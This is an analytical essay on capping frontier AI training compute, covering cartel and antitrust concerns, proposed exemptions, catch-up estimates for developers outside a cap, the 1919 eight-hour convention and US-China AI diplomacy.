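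The cost saving that the magazine describes would be real, and it is the same gain that Alpha and Beta, the two companies in the earlier example, make when a cap binds them both. Companies in a cartel also gain by competing less, but their customers lose. The companies' profits are the same in either case, so to tell the two apart, a regulator would have to ask whether the cancelled training would have done the public more good than harm.

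The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope's plan would have organised firms with at least 50 employees into trade associations that kept prices high. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because exempt firms usually undermine a cartel by charging less. Companies trying to suppress newcomers would want the rules to cover those newcomers, but Anthropic's framework exempts small developers. According to Amuse on X, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has also said that federal rules should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories". A threshold can still help the leaders if a challenger has to start bearing the costs of complying just as it becomes a serious competitor.

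The magazine's other comparison, to American railway companies, is stronger. The companies wanted the law to make them publish their rates so that no cartel member could secretly offer discounts. Outside evaluators would similarly show each AI company whether the others were keeping to the agreed pace, and a safety agreement needs that check as much as a cartel does.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He doubts that evaluators would remain independent if they worked beside company employees for a fifth of the pay, since many would soon apply for jobs there. He wants government to set and enforce the rules, as it does when it places supervisors in banks. He objects to who would design and police a limit, so his argument would not count against a universal cap that Congress set despite the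 companies' opposition.

The reaction to Amodei's plans is mixed evidence about motives. Altman and Musk welcomed his September essay, as the cartel theory would predict. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the more detailed proposals of 30 November were received coolly outside Anthropic. A company can also profit from a rule that the public needs, as Wedgwood and Minton may have done when they asked for limits on child labour in the potteries.

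### Can competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing on a cap among themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their benefits. One is an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause in training closely resembles such an agreement.

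Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a group of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought anything from them. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that.

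The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one developer's failure in a safety test leads the others to pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, its position is harder to defend. A formal pact among the companies is riskiest, because the promises, inspections and penalties that would make it work would also provide the evidence a prosecutor would need.

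Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter even plainly useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect such work with an exemption like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". A cap agreed among developers would need permission to limit output, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

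Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term. Companies that stop training because the law requires it are not conspiring, so those that want a slowdown have a practical reason to ask for a compulsory cap. Such a cap would also bind rivals that refuse to join a voluntary one.

### One joint laboratory

In 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed letting a single international laboratory train above a cap that would bind everyone else. The best argument for this exemption is that it would keep the benefits of advanced AI without a race to develop it. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take risks to beat one another, so a laboratory with no rivals would have no reason to take them. There would also be fewer dangerous projects. If ten companies each ran an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95^10, or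 about 40%, compared with 5% for a single laboratory that was equally careful.

Critics reply that if training above the cap is safe, every country will want to do it for its own projects, and if it isn't safe, an international laboratory shouldn't do it either.

Amodei gives a reason to doubt this, although he is not defending a joint laboratory. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they are willing to hold it back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a careful laboratory could safely train a model that a careless one could not. But care helps only if someone knows how to make the model safe. If no existing method could control a model of a certain size and the chance of disaster were 80%, the joint laboratory would face the same 80% chance. The exemption therefore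 makes sense only if the main danger is that developers will rush, rather than that nobody knows how to control the model.

An exemption for a single laboratory would be easier to check than most, because inspectors would know its sites and could treat any other large cluster as suspect. The laboratory's models would still need strong protection, because a thief who copied one would have a model that no capped developer could lawfully train.

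### Governments and armed forces

A government may refuse any cap that binds its own armed forces because it fears an enemy will cheat. It may also want the most capable models so that it can find weaknesses in its own computer systems before an attacker does. Such a government might support a limit on private companies only if it is exempt itself.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives bill already excludes risks from lawful federal activity. For example, a developer assessing its model under the bill would not have to count the chance that the armed forces would lawfully use it in an operation that killed hundreds of people. The exclusion concerns how the government uses a model, so it would not by itself let a government laboratory train a model of unlimited size.

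A military exemption from a cap would probably cover private companies too, since armed forces often pay contractors to build things. A company could train a model above the ceiling for the defence ministry, and its engineers would take what they learned back to their commercial work. The model might also escape the ministry's control as easily as it could escape a company's.

Defence is the hardest purpose to verify. Inspectors can visit a commercial data centre and ask what the company is training there, but armed forces keep such work secret and could describe almost any general model as useful for defence. A narrower exemption would let armed forces use any model trained within the cap for any lawful purpose, but not train a larger one. That would give them less than they wanted, and other governments would still need some way to count the armed forces' chips.

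### Safety research

Exempting safety research has an obvious appeal, since a slowdown is meant to give that research time to catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic's 14-day wait before anyone can use a new model to build a stronger one reportedly does not apply to safety work. If AI can speed up safety research as much as it sped up model development, safety researchers get two weeks of that help first.

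But researchers can't always separate safety work from work that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began largely as a way to make AI follow human wishes. It also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial race. A better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning could likewise make the model safer and more capable.

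The exemption is easier to defend for using an existing model than for training a larger one. Evaluators can read an existing model's instructions and see what it worked on. But a developer that exceeds the training cap, citing safety research, ends up with a more capable model that it can later use for any purpose.

A developer could also exploit the exemption by relabelling ordinary training. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a run uses 1.4 × 10^26. If the developer describes 4 × 10^25 of it as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and the law excludes such training from the count, the run complies. Casper and colleagues warn that leaving parts of the development process out of a compute count lets developers hide them from oversight. A regulator could avoid this by counting all training compute and granting a fixed extra allowance for safety work that outside evaluators had approved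 in advance.

### Narrow scientific models

A model that predicts protein shapes may need a great deal of compute but cannot plan a cyberattack or write the code for its successor. If the main fear is losing control of a general intelligence, capping such models would slow medical research for little gain in safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan also exclude narrow systems from their proposal, such as those that process insurance claims.

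The FRONTIER Act does the same through its definition of a foundation model, which must be trained on a broad set of data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on protein structures fails at least the first requirement, so the bill would place no obligations on its developer even if training it took 10^27 FLOP.

But a narrow model can still be dangerous. One that designs useful proteins might also design a toxin, which is why the 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more complicated case, in which a company has a capable AI agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model as a source of information. Regulators would miss this risk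 if they assessed each model separately when granting exemptions.

An exemption for specialised models is easier to check than one for safety research or defence, because a model's training data and abilities are better evidence than its developer's intentions. Inspectors can examine the data and test whether the model can do anything outside its field. They should be most suspicious of a model that needs ordinary language to do its job. For example, a medical assistant that talks to patients has usually learned from the same broad text as any other chatbot, so it has abilities outside medicine even if its developer calls it a medical model.

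## How soon would developers outside a cap catch up?

A cap can fail to hold back two kinds of developer. Exempt developers may lawfully train above the cap because of their size, purpose or country, and they can catch up by buying more chips. Unmonitored developers must obey the cap, but they use so little compute that nobody checks whether they do. Buying many chips would attract attention, so they have to wait for methods that get more out of the chips they have.

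An exempt developer could catch up quickly. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP and an exempt start-up's largest run used 10^25. If its runs grow at the same rate, it will reach the cap in about 1.4 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 5). A year later, it could use five times as much compute as any capped rival.

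### How long an unmonitored developer would need

Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by the AI company Cohere, notes that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many.

Suppose inspectors don't monitor runs below 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap. A developer at that level can match what the capped companies can do today once training has become 100 times more efficient. If efficiency multiplies by g every year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves as much as one of 10^24 × g^t FLOP does now. Setting this equal to the cap gives the waiting time:

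years = ln(cap ÷ unmonitored level) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

With a sixfold yearly gain, catching up takes ln(100) ÷ ln(6) = 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years. The table shows how this time changes with the yearly gain and the level below which nobody checks.

| Yearly efficiency gain | No monitoring below 10^24 FLOP | No monitoring below 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
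| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 times | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The capped companies would also improve their methods during this time. If everyone's methods improve equally fast, the capped companies' hundredfold advantage in compute would keep the unmonitored developer 2.6 years behind. That developer would still eventually gain abilities that the cap had limited to inspected companies.

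Developers outside a stricter cap would catch up sooner because the permitted level is lower. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100 chips could secretly do a fifth of the permitted training in a year. If better methods made training six times as efficient each year, the cluster would match the permitted level in about 11 months. But it would reach any particular dangerous ability on the same date as under a looser cap, unless the stricter cap also slowed the improvement in methods.

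### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The lowest comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023 and counts only improvements in pre-training. Newer estimates also include some of the gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning.

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The paper estimates the effect of compute alone by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained by the same method. Ability rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The best models also gained 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. Without better methods, developers would have had to multiply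 their compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year to make the same gain.

This calculation depends on only 12 Meta models from three generations. Ho and colleagues get a yearly gain of 4 if they use only the second generation and 20 if they use only the third.

Scher (2025) used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, chose a series of ability levels and recorded the least compute any model had needed to reach each one. For the typical level, this amount fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average is nearly 60-fold, but one level where compute fell almost 30,000-fold a year pulls it up. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

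A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of this result. Without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 13-fold in a year.

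The estimates also measure different things. Ho and colleagues mainly estimate how much the best models gain from better methods, whereas Scher estimates how little compute other developers need to match an existing result. Matching is easier, because imitators know the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. An unmonitored developer is an imitator, so a figure of 10 or 20 probably describes its progress better than 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. In the example with a hundredfold gap, a figure of 10 means a wait of two years, and the 80% range means a wait of 1.2 to 6.6 years.

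Secrecy could lengthen the wait. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. If the capped companies had secret methods that were five times as efficient as the outsider's, the gap to close would be 500-fold instead of 100-fold. At a sixfold yearly gain, the wait would rise from 2.6 years to 3.5.

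Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Better methods matter more for reaching levels that others have already passed. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold in about two years. A developer outside the cap with few chips is therefore much more likely to reproduce existing abilities than to develop new ones.

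### Would a cap slow the improvement in methods?

The formula treats the yearly gain as fixed, but a cap could reduce it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These features and other improvements reported by researchers explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

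Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute. According to Epoch AI, it was about 6 times more efficient than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the measured progress in methods therefore happened because developers trained larger models, which a cap would prevent.

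A gain of less than 100-fold in 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an outsider would need at least 11 years to close a hundredfold gap, but the outsider in the example would probably improve far faster. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments that used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of what the outsider could use. The outsider can also use a transformer from the start.

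A cap could also make new methods harder to test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that developing and checking the most important past advances took large amounts of compute. If a cap reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold, the outsider would wait 4.2 years instead of 2.6. This effect would be weaker if the cap applied only to final training runs and left companies free to experiment.

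Researchers might find ways around the shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests they could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, run those experiments more efficiently, or look for methods that need less compute. Capped companies would have a strong reason to try, since better methods would be their main lawful way to improve their models.

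AI could also speed up the research itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an industry with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI learns to do more kinds of research task and also does more research per unit of compute, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. If they held in reality, the yearly gain would keep rising and the outsider would catch up sooner than the formula predicts. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, the most likely way a cap would slow research.

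Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research for a slowdown to last more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people capable of advancing the field. That would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, and it would intrude far more on scientific work than a limit on compute would.

### Shortcuts

A developer outside the cap could catch up sooner by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, according to Epoch AI. If distillation cut the developer's compute needs tenfold, a hundredfold gap would shrink to tenfold and the wait would halve. At a sixfold yearly gain, closing the remaining gap would take 1.3 years. Scher's estimate already includes models trained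 this way, so the saving from distillation should not be added to it. A student rarely surpasses its teacher by copying alone, so distillation mainly spreads abilities that another developer has already reached.

Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute to answer each question. Pistillo and Villalobos think this can often replace 99% of the training compute. In those cases, an outsider could close the hundredfold gap immediately, though each answer would take far more compute. Barnett points out that if dangerous uses needed that much compute to run, they might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitored.

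Several outsiders could also train one model together. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in a year, a fifth of a 10^26 cap, if linking them over the internet did not reduce their efficiency. To prevent this, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A competent group might hide its traffic, and a smaller permitted size would require more inspections.

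The fastest way to catch up is to download a model that someone else has trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag in cybersecurity was longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

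The true lags may be longer than these estimates, because developers can prepare their models for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the four-month lag could be closer to eight months. The four-month estimate also describes companies that can afford to train large models. It doesn't show how quickly a developer with 16 chips could train one, though that developer can use an open model on the day it comes out.

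A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best cybersecurity score, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### How much does one outsider matter?

The number of developers able to pass a cap could grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They projected growth in total AI compute and assumed that developers would divide it among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

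| Training compute | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast assumes that no law restricts developers, and its data leave out many less prominent models. Several of the models could also come from one company. Still, the forecast suggests that an exemption that helps almost nobody when a law passes could cover dozens of models a few years later.

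Whether even one exempt developer defeats a cap depends on how the harm arises. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island whose residents each maintain a section of the sea wall. The lowest section determines whether the island floods. Other shared goods, such as clean air, depend on everyone's total effort, so one person's neglect does limited damage.

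A single uncontrollable AI model might harm everyone, so the overall risk from loss of control could depend mostly on the most reckless developer. Suppose one reckless developer has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and nine careful ones have a 1% chance each, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 54%. A cap that removes the risk from the nine careful developers lowers it only to 50%, while a cap that removes the risk from only the reckless one lowers it to 9%. A voluntary cap is therefore weak against this kind of harm if the most reckless developers are the most likely to refuse it.

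If the ten developers were equally careful, exempting one would do much less damage. If each had a 5% risk of causing a disaster, as in the earlier example of ten separate projects, capping nine would cut the overall risk from about 40% to 5%, as long as the exempt developer did not become less careful.

A cap can delay a disaster even if a single exempt training run would be enough to cause one. If the exempt developer is two years behind, the cap could postpone the danger by up to two years. The delay helps only if safety researchers use it well and the exempt developer does not speed up.

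Other harms depend more on the overall pace of AI development, which affects how quickly workers have to change jobs, for example. Suppose ten developers each produce one unit of progress a year, and a cap halves the output of any developer it covers. Capping all ten reduces the total from 10 to 5, while exempting one leaves it at 5.5, so the partial cap achieves 90% of the reduction. If customers and researchers moved to the exempt developer and doubled its output, the total would be 6.5, and the partial cap would still achieve 70% of the reduction.

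A single exemption could put everyone at risk if the exempt developer trained one of the most dangerous models and then published it or let someone steal it. A cap on training would no longer contain the danger. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

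### Lower ceilings, registered chips and closed weights

A government could lower the cap each year to offset better methods. With a sixfold yearly gain, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep the permitted ability the same. By the catch-up formula, it would reach 10^24, the level below which nobody checks, after 2.6 years. The cap would then become unenforceable unless monitoring had improved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore concludes that inspectors must monitor more compute over time or begin by monitoring a large amount.

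Choosing how fast to lower the cap would be difficult because estimates of how quickly methods improve differ so much. If the cap fell sixfold a year but methods improved 20-fold, developers could still gain as much ability each year as they would from more than tripling their compute. If methods improved only threefold, developers would have to build weaker models every year. A regulator could correct the rate by testing how capable models trained at the cap had become. Heim also wants regulators to update compute thresholds as the technology changes, but the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds, not lower them.

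A falling cap would eventually limit university laboratories too. Exempting them then would defeat its purpose, because better methods would let them build what only the largest companies could build when the cap began.

Kumar and Manning consider thresholds that move with the largest training run. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, so a regulator's workload would stay fairly stable. Such a threshold suits a reporting rule but not a cap, because if the largest run grew fivefold a year, so would the limit.

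Registering chips would give governments more time by reducing the amount of compute a developer could use for training without being noticed. Each tenfold reduction adds about 2.1 years to the wait at a threefold yearly gain, 1.3 years at sixfold, and seven months at 60-fold. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Most existing AI computing power is also in a fairly small number of large data centres. Smuggled chips and secret military clusters would be harder to find. Registration would become impractical if better methods let someone train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

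Limits on publishing weights would block the fastest way for outsiders to catch up. They would have to begin before a dangerous model came out, since nobody can recall published copies. They would also prevent independent researchers from studying the most capable models in detail and small companies from building on them. To reduce these losses, a government could apply the limits only to models that test above a set level of dangerous ability. Outsiders could still buy access to a closed model and train on its answers, unless its owner detected and blocked them. An American limit would not stop Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, from publishing its models.

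## Can a cap start with some countries and add the rest later?

An American cap on AI training would not stop a company in China from training larger models. Governments faced a similar problem when they considered shortening the working day, because a country that acted alone might lose factory orders to countries with longer hours. In 1919 they tried to solve it with a treaty that countries could join at different times and, in some cases, on different terms.

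### The eight-hour convention of 1919

The peace settlement after the First World War created the International Labour Organization (ILO). Its constitution says that a nation that fails to adopt humane working conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve their own. At the first ILO conference, in Washington, delegates adopted the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention* (1919), which set an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week for industry. The convention covered factories, mines, construction and railways, but not farms or businesses that employed only members of one family.

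The delegates set looser limits for some less industrialised countries. Japan could keep a 57-hour week for most workers, or 60 hours in raw silk. In British India, the ILO set a 60-hour week for factories, mines and some railway work, and left stricter limits to a later conference. China, Persia and Siam had no limit for the time being. India ratified the convention in 1921, but Japan never did, even though its limit was nine hours a week looser than the general one.

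The convention needed only two ratifications to take effect, and Greece and Romania had both ratified it by June 1921. The large industrial countries were more cautious. France ratified in 1927 on condition that Germany and Britain did so too, and neither ever did. Italy, Austria and Latvia also attached conditions. France already had its own eight-hour law, so French workers' hours were limited without German ratification, but the French government could loosen that law without breaking a treaty.

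Britain did not ratify the convention, even though many of its industries had reduced their hours by agreement with the unions. Its governments objected that the strict overtime rules conflicted with some of these agreements, especially on the railways. In 1926 the labour ministers of Britain, France, Germany, Belgium and Italy met in London and agreed on a common interpretation of the disputed rules. Britain still did not ratify, and later asked the ILO to revise the convention.

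By 2013, 52 countries had ratified the eight-hour convention, though New Zealand had since withdrawn. It is hard to say how much the convention shortened the working day, because several European countries had passed eight-hour laws before they could have ratified it. Germany introduced an eight-hour day in 1918 and loosened it in 1923, having made no international commitment that might have prevented this. Ratification did not guarantee results. Canada ratified in 1935, but two years later its final court of appeal at the time ruled that hours of work were mostly a matter for the provinces.

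An AI cap would need far fewer members than the convention, because only a few countries have companies that can train frontier models. But each missing country would matter more. A country with a 48-hour week could lose some trade to one with a 60-hour week and still benefit from its shorter hours. Under an AI cap, a single uncapped country could build the model that the others had agreed not to build.

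### How long would the American lead last?

Amodei's September plan also starts with democracies and leaves authoritarian states until later, though he says its steps need not happen strictly in order. According to thezvi, he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

He also hopes that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two before models become dangerously capable. The American lead may be too short for that, since he estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept up their pace, the lead would be gone within a year.

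A cap on compute would use up the lead more slowly than a pause would. Suppose the United States stops its largest training runs from growing. Each year before the cap, their compute grew fivefold and better methods made each operation six times as productive, so the combined gain was equivalent to having 5 × 6 = 30 times as much compute. Under the cap, only the sixfold gain from better methods remains. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of ability, American progress falls to ln 6 ÷ ln 30, or about 53%, of its earlier pace.

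Suppose also that Chinese methods improve sixfold a year and Chinese training compute grows k-fold. The lead then lasts for

months = lead in months × ln 30 ÷ ln k

| Yearly growth in Chinese training compute | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 13 months | 25 months |
| 3 times | 19 months | 37 months |
| 2 times | 29 months | 59 months |

In the top row, the Americans spend 13 months making progress that would once have taken about seven, so they gain six months for safety research before China catches up. In the bottom row, a six-month lead gives them an extra 14 months and a 12-month lead gives them 28. An extra year or two is therefore realistic if the lead is near the top of Amodei's range or if China is short of chips. The calculation leaves out secret projects and assumes the cap doesn't slow improvement in methods on either side.

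It also assumes that China would improve its methods just as quickly if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, because Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from the leaders. They train on the answers of American models, adopt techniques that others have already tested, and pick up ideas from published research, gossip and possibly espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these sources.

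ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the United States' lead over China or even widen it. Suppose that Chinese laboratories could learn only from released models and were always seven months behind the best of them. If American companies held back each model for another six months, the Chinese laboratories would fall 13 months behind the best unreleased one. ChinaTalk thinks limits on compute or automated research, by contrast, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Release delays give researchers time to test a model before the public has it, but they do not slow the growth of AI's abilities or reduce the danger from models that companies use internally.

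ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be on its own is the least certain part of the argument, because nobody has observed Chinese laboratories without an American frontier to follow. Those laboratories might put more effort into original research if they had less to copy. Mowshowitz is more confident than Amodei about the American lead and especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. He thinks that if China were the only worry, governments could find ways to manage it.

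Another reply is that the lead may matter less than claimed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors unimportant. These doubts weaken the case for putting the lead above everything else, but losing it could still be dangerous.

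### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Adding China to a cap would require the US and Chinese governments to cooperate, and they have so far agreed to very little. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, and both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, and neither mentions a limit on training.

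The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the dialogue now existed and that work on the warning channel was under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported the speech on 11 November. Bessent also expected the countries to share how they test advanced models before release. That could help a future cap, since two governments are more likely to agree on a limit if they measure danger in the same way.

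Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it and still train ever larger models.

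Even the warning channel requires new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require reporting if Congress passed it. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

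Trump has ruled out an international limit for now. He told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two remarks are compatible if he means separate national rules that don't slow development.

China's official position is also vague. Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which most advocates and most opponents of a cap could accept. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after the September visit, the Chinese foreign ministry said all parties could discuss AI in depth and "seek consensus". China neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace in either statement.

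Chinese scholars have responded more directly. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai examined Anthropic's suggestion in June that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. It concluded that a slowdown would need both the United States and China, but also described the suggestion as part of a strategy to strengthen Anthropic's market position. An American company that wants China to join a cap will have to overcome that suspicion, especially if it also lobbies to keep chips from China.

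### A cap that waits for named countries

A treaty could be written to take effect only after certain countries had all ratified it, so that none of them had to slow down before the others. France tried to protect itself this way with its conditional ratification. For AI, those countries would have to include at least the United States and China.

Once such a cap is in force, each member could be deterred from cheating by the fear that the others would resume training if it did, and the same fear could keep rival companies to a shared pace. This would work only if cheating were detected in time, so members would have to let foreign inspectors count chips and check large data centres. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that rivals would accept such inspections. The group had promoted a neutral body to investigate who was behind cyberattacks,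 and it concluded that designing such an institution is easier than persuading states to join it, especially if they must share data and might lose an advantage.

Requiring more countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect makes its coverage more complete but makes it less likely to start. If each country had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, a treaty that needed two of them would have a 64% chance of taking effect, and one that needed ten would have an 11% chance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it is still not in force after 30 years, although nearly every country has stopped testing.

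Developers who expected a cap on new training might also rush to finish their largest models before the treaty took effect. Governments could discourage this by applying the cap to models finished after the signing date, but that would work only if developers believed the treaty would eventually take effect.

Requiring fewer countries to join before the treaty takes effect would help. It could begin once countries with, say, 90% of the world's AI compute had joined, so that small countries couldn't veto it. The United States still could, and so could China if it held more than a tenth of the compute. Trump's opposition alone would currently keep such a treaty from taking effect.

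### A coalition that restricts chips to outsiders

The governments most willing to cap their developers could begin without the rest and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls against autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

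Chips are a promising source of pressure because democracies have a large lead in computing power, as Anthropic argues in its scenarios for US–Chinese competition in 2028. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under American control that could let China catch up. If restricting that access slowed the growth of Chinese training compute from fivefold a year to twofold, a capped United States would keep its lead more than twice as long, as the table of leads shows.

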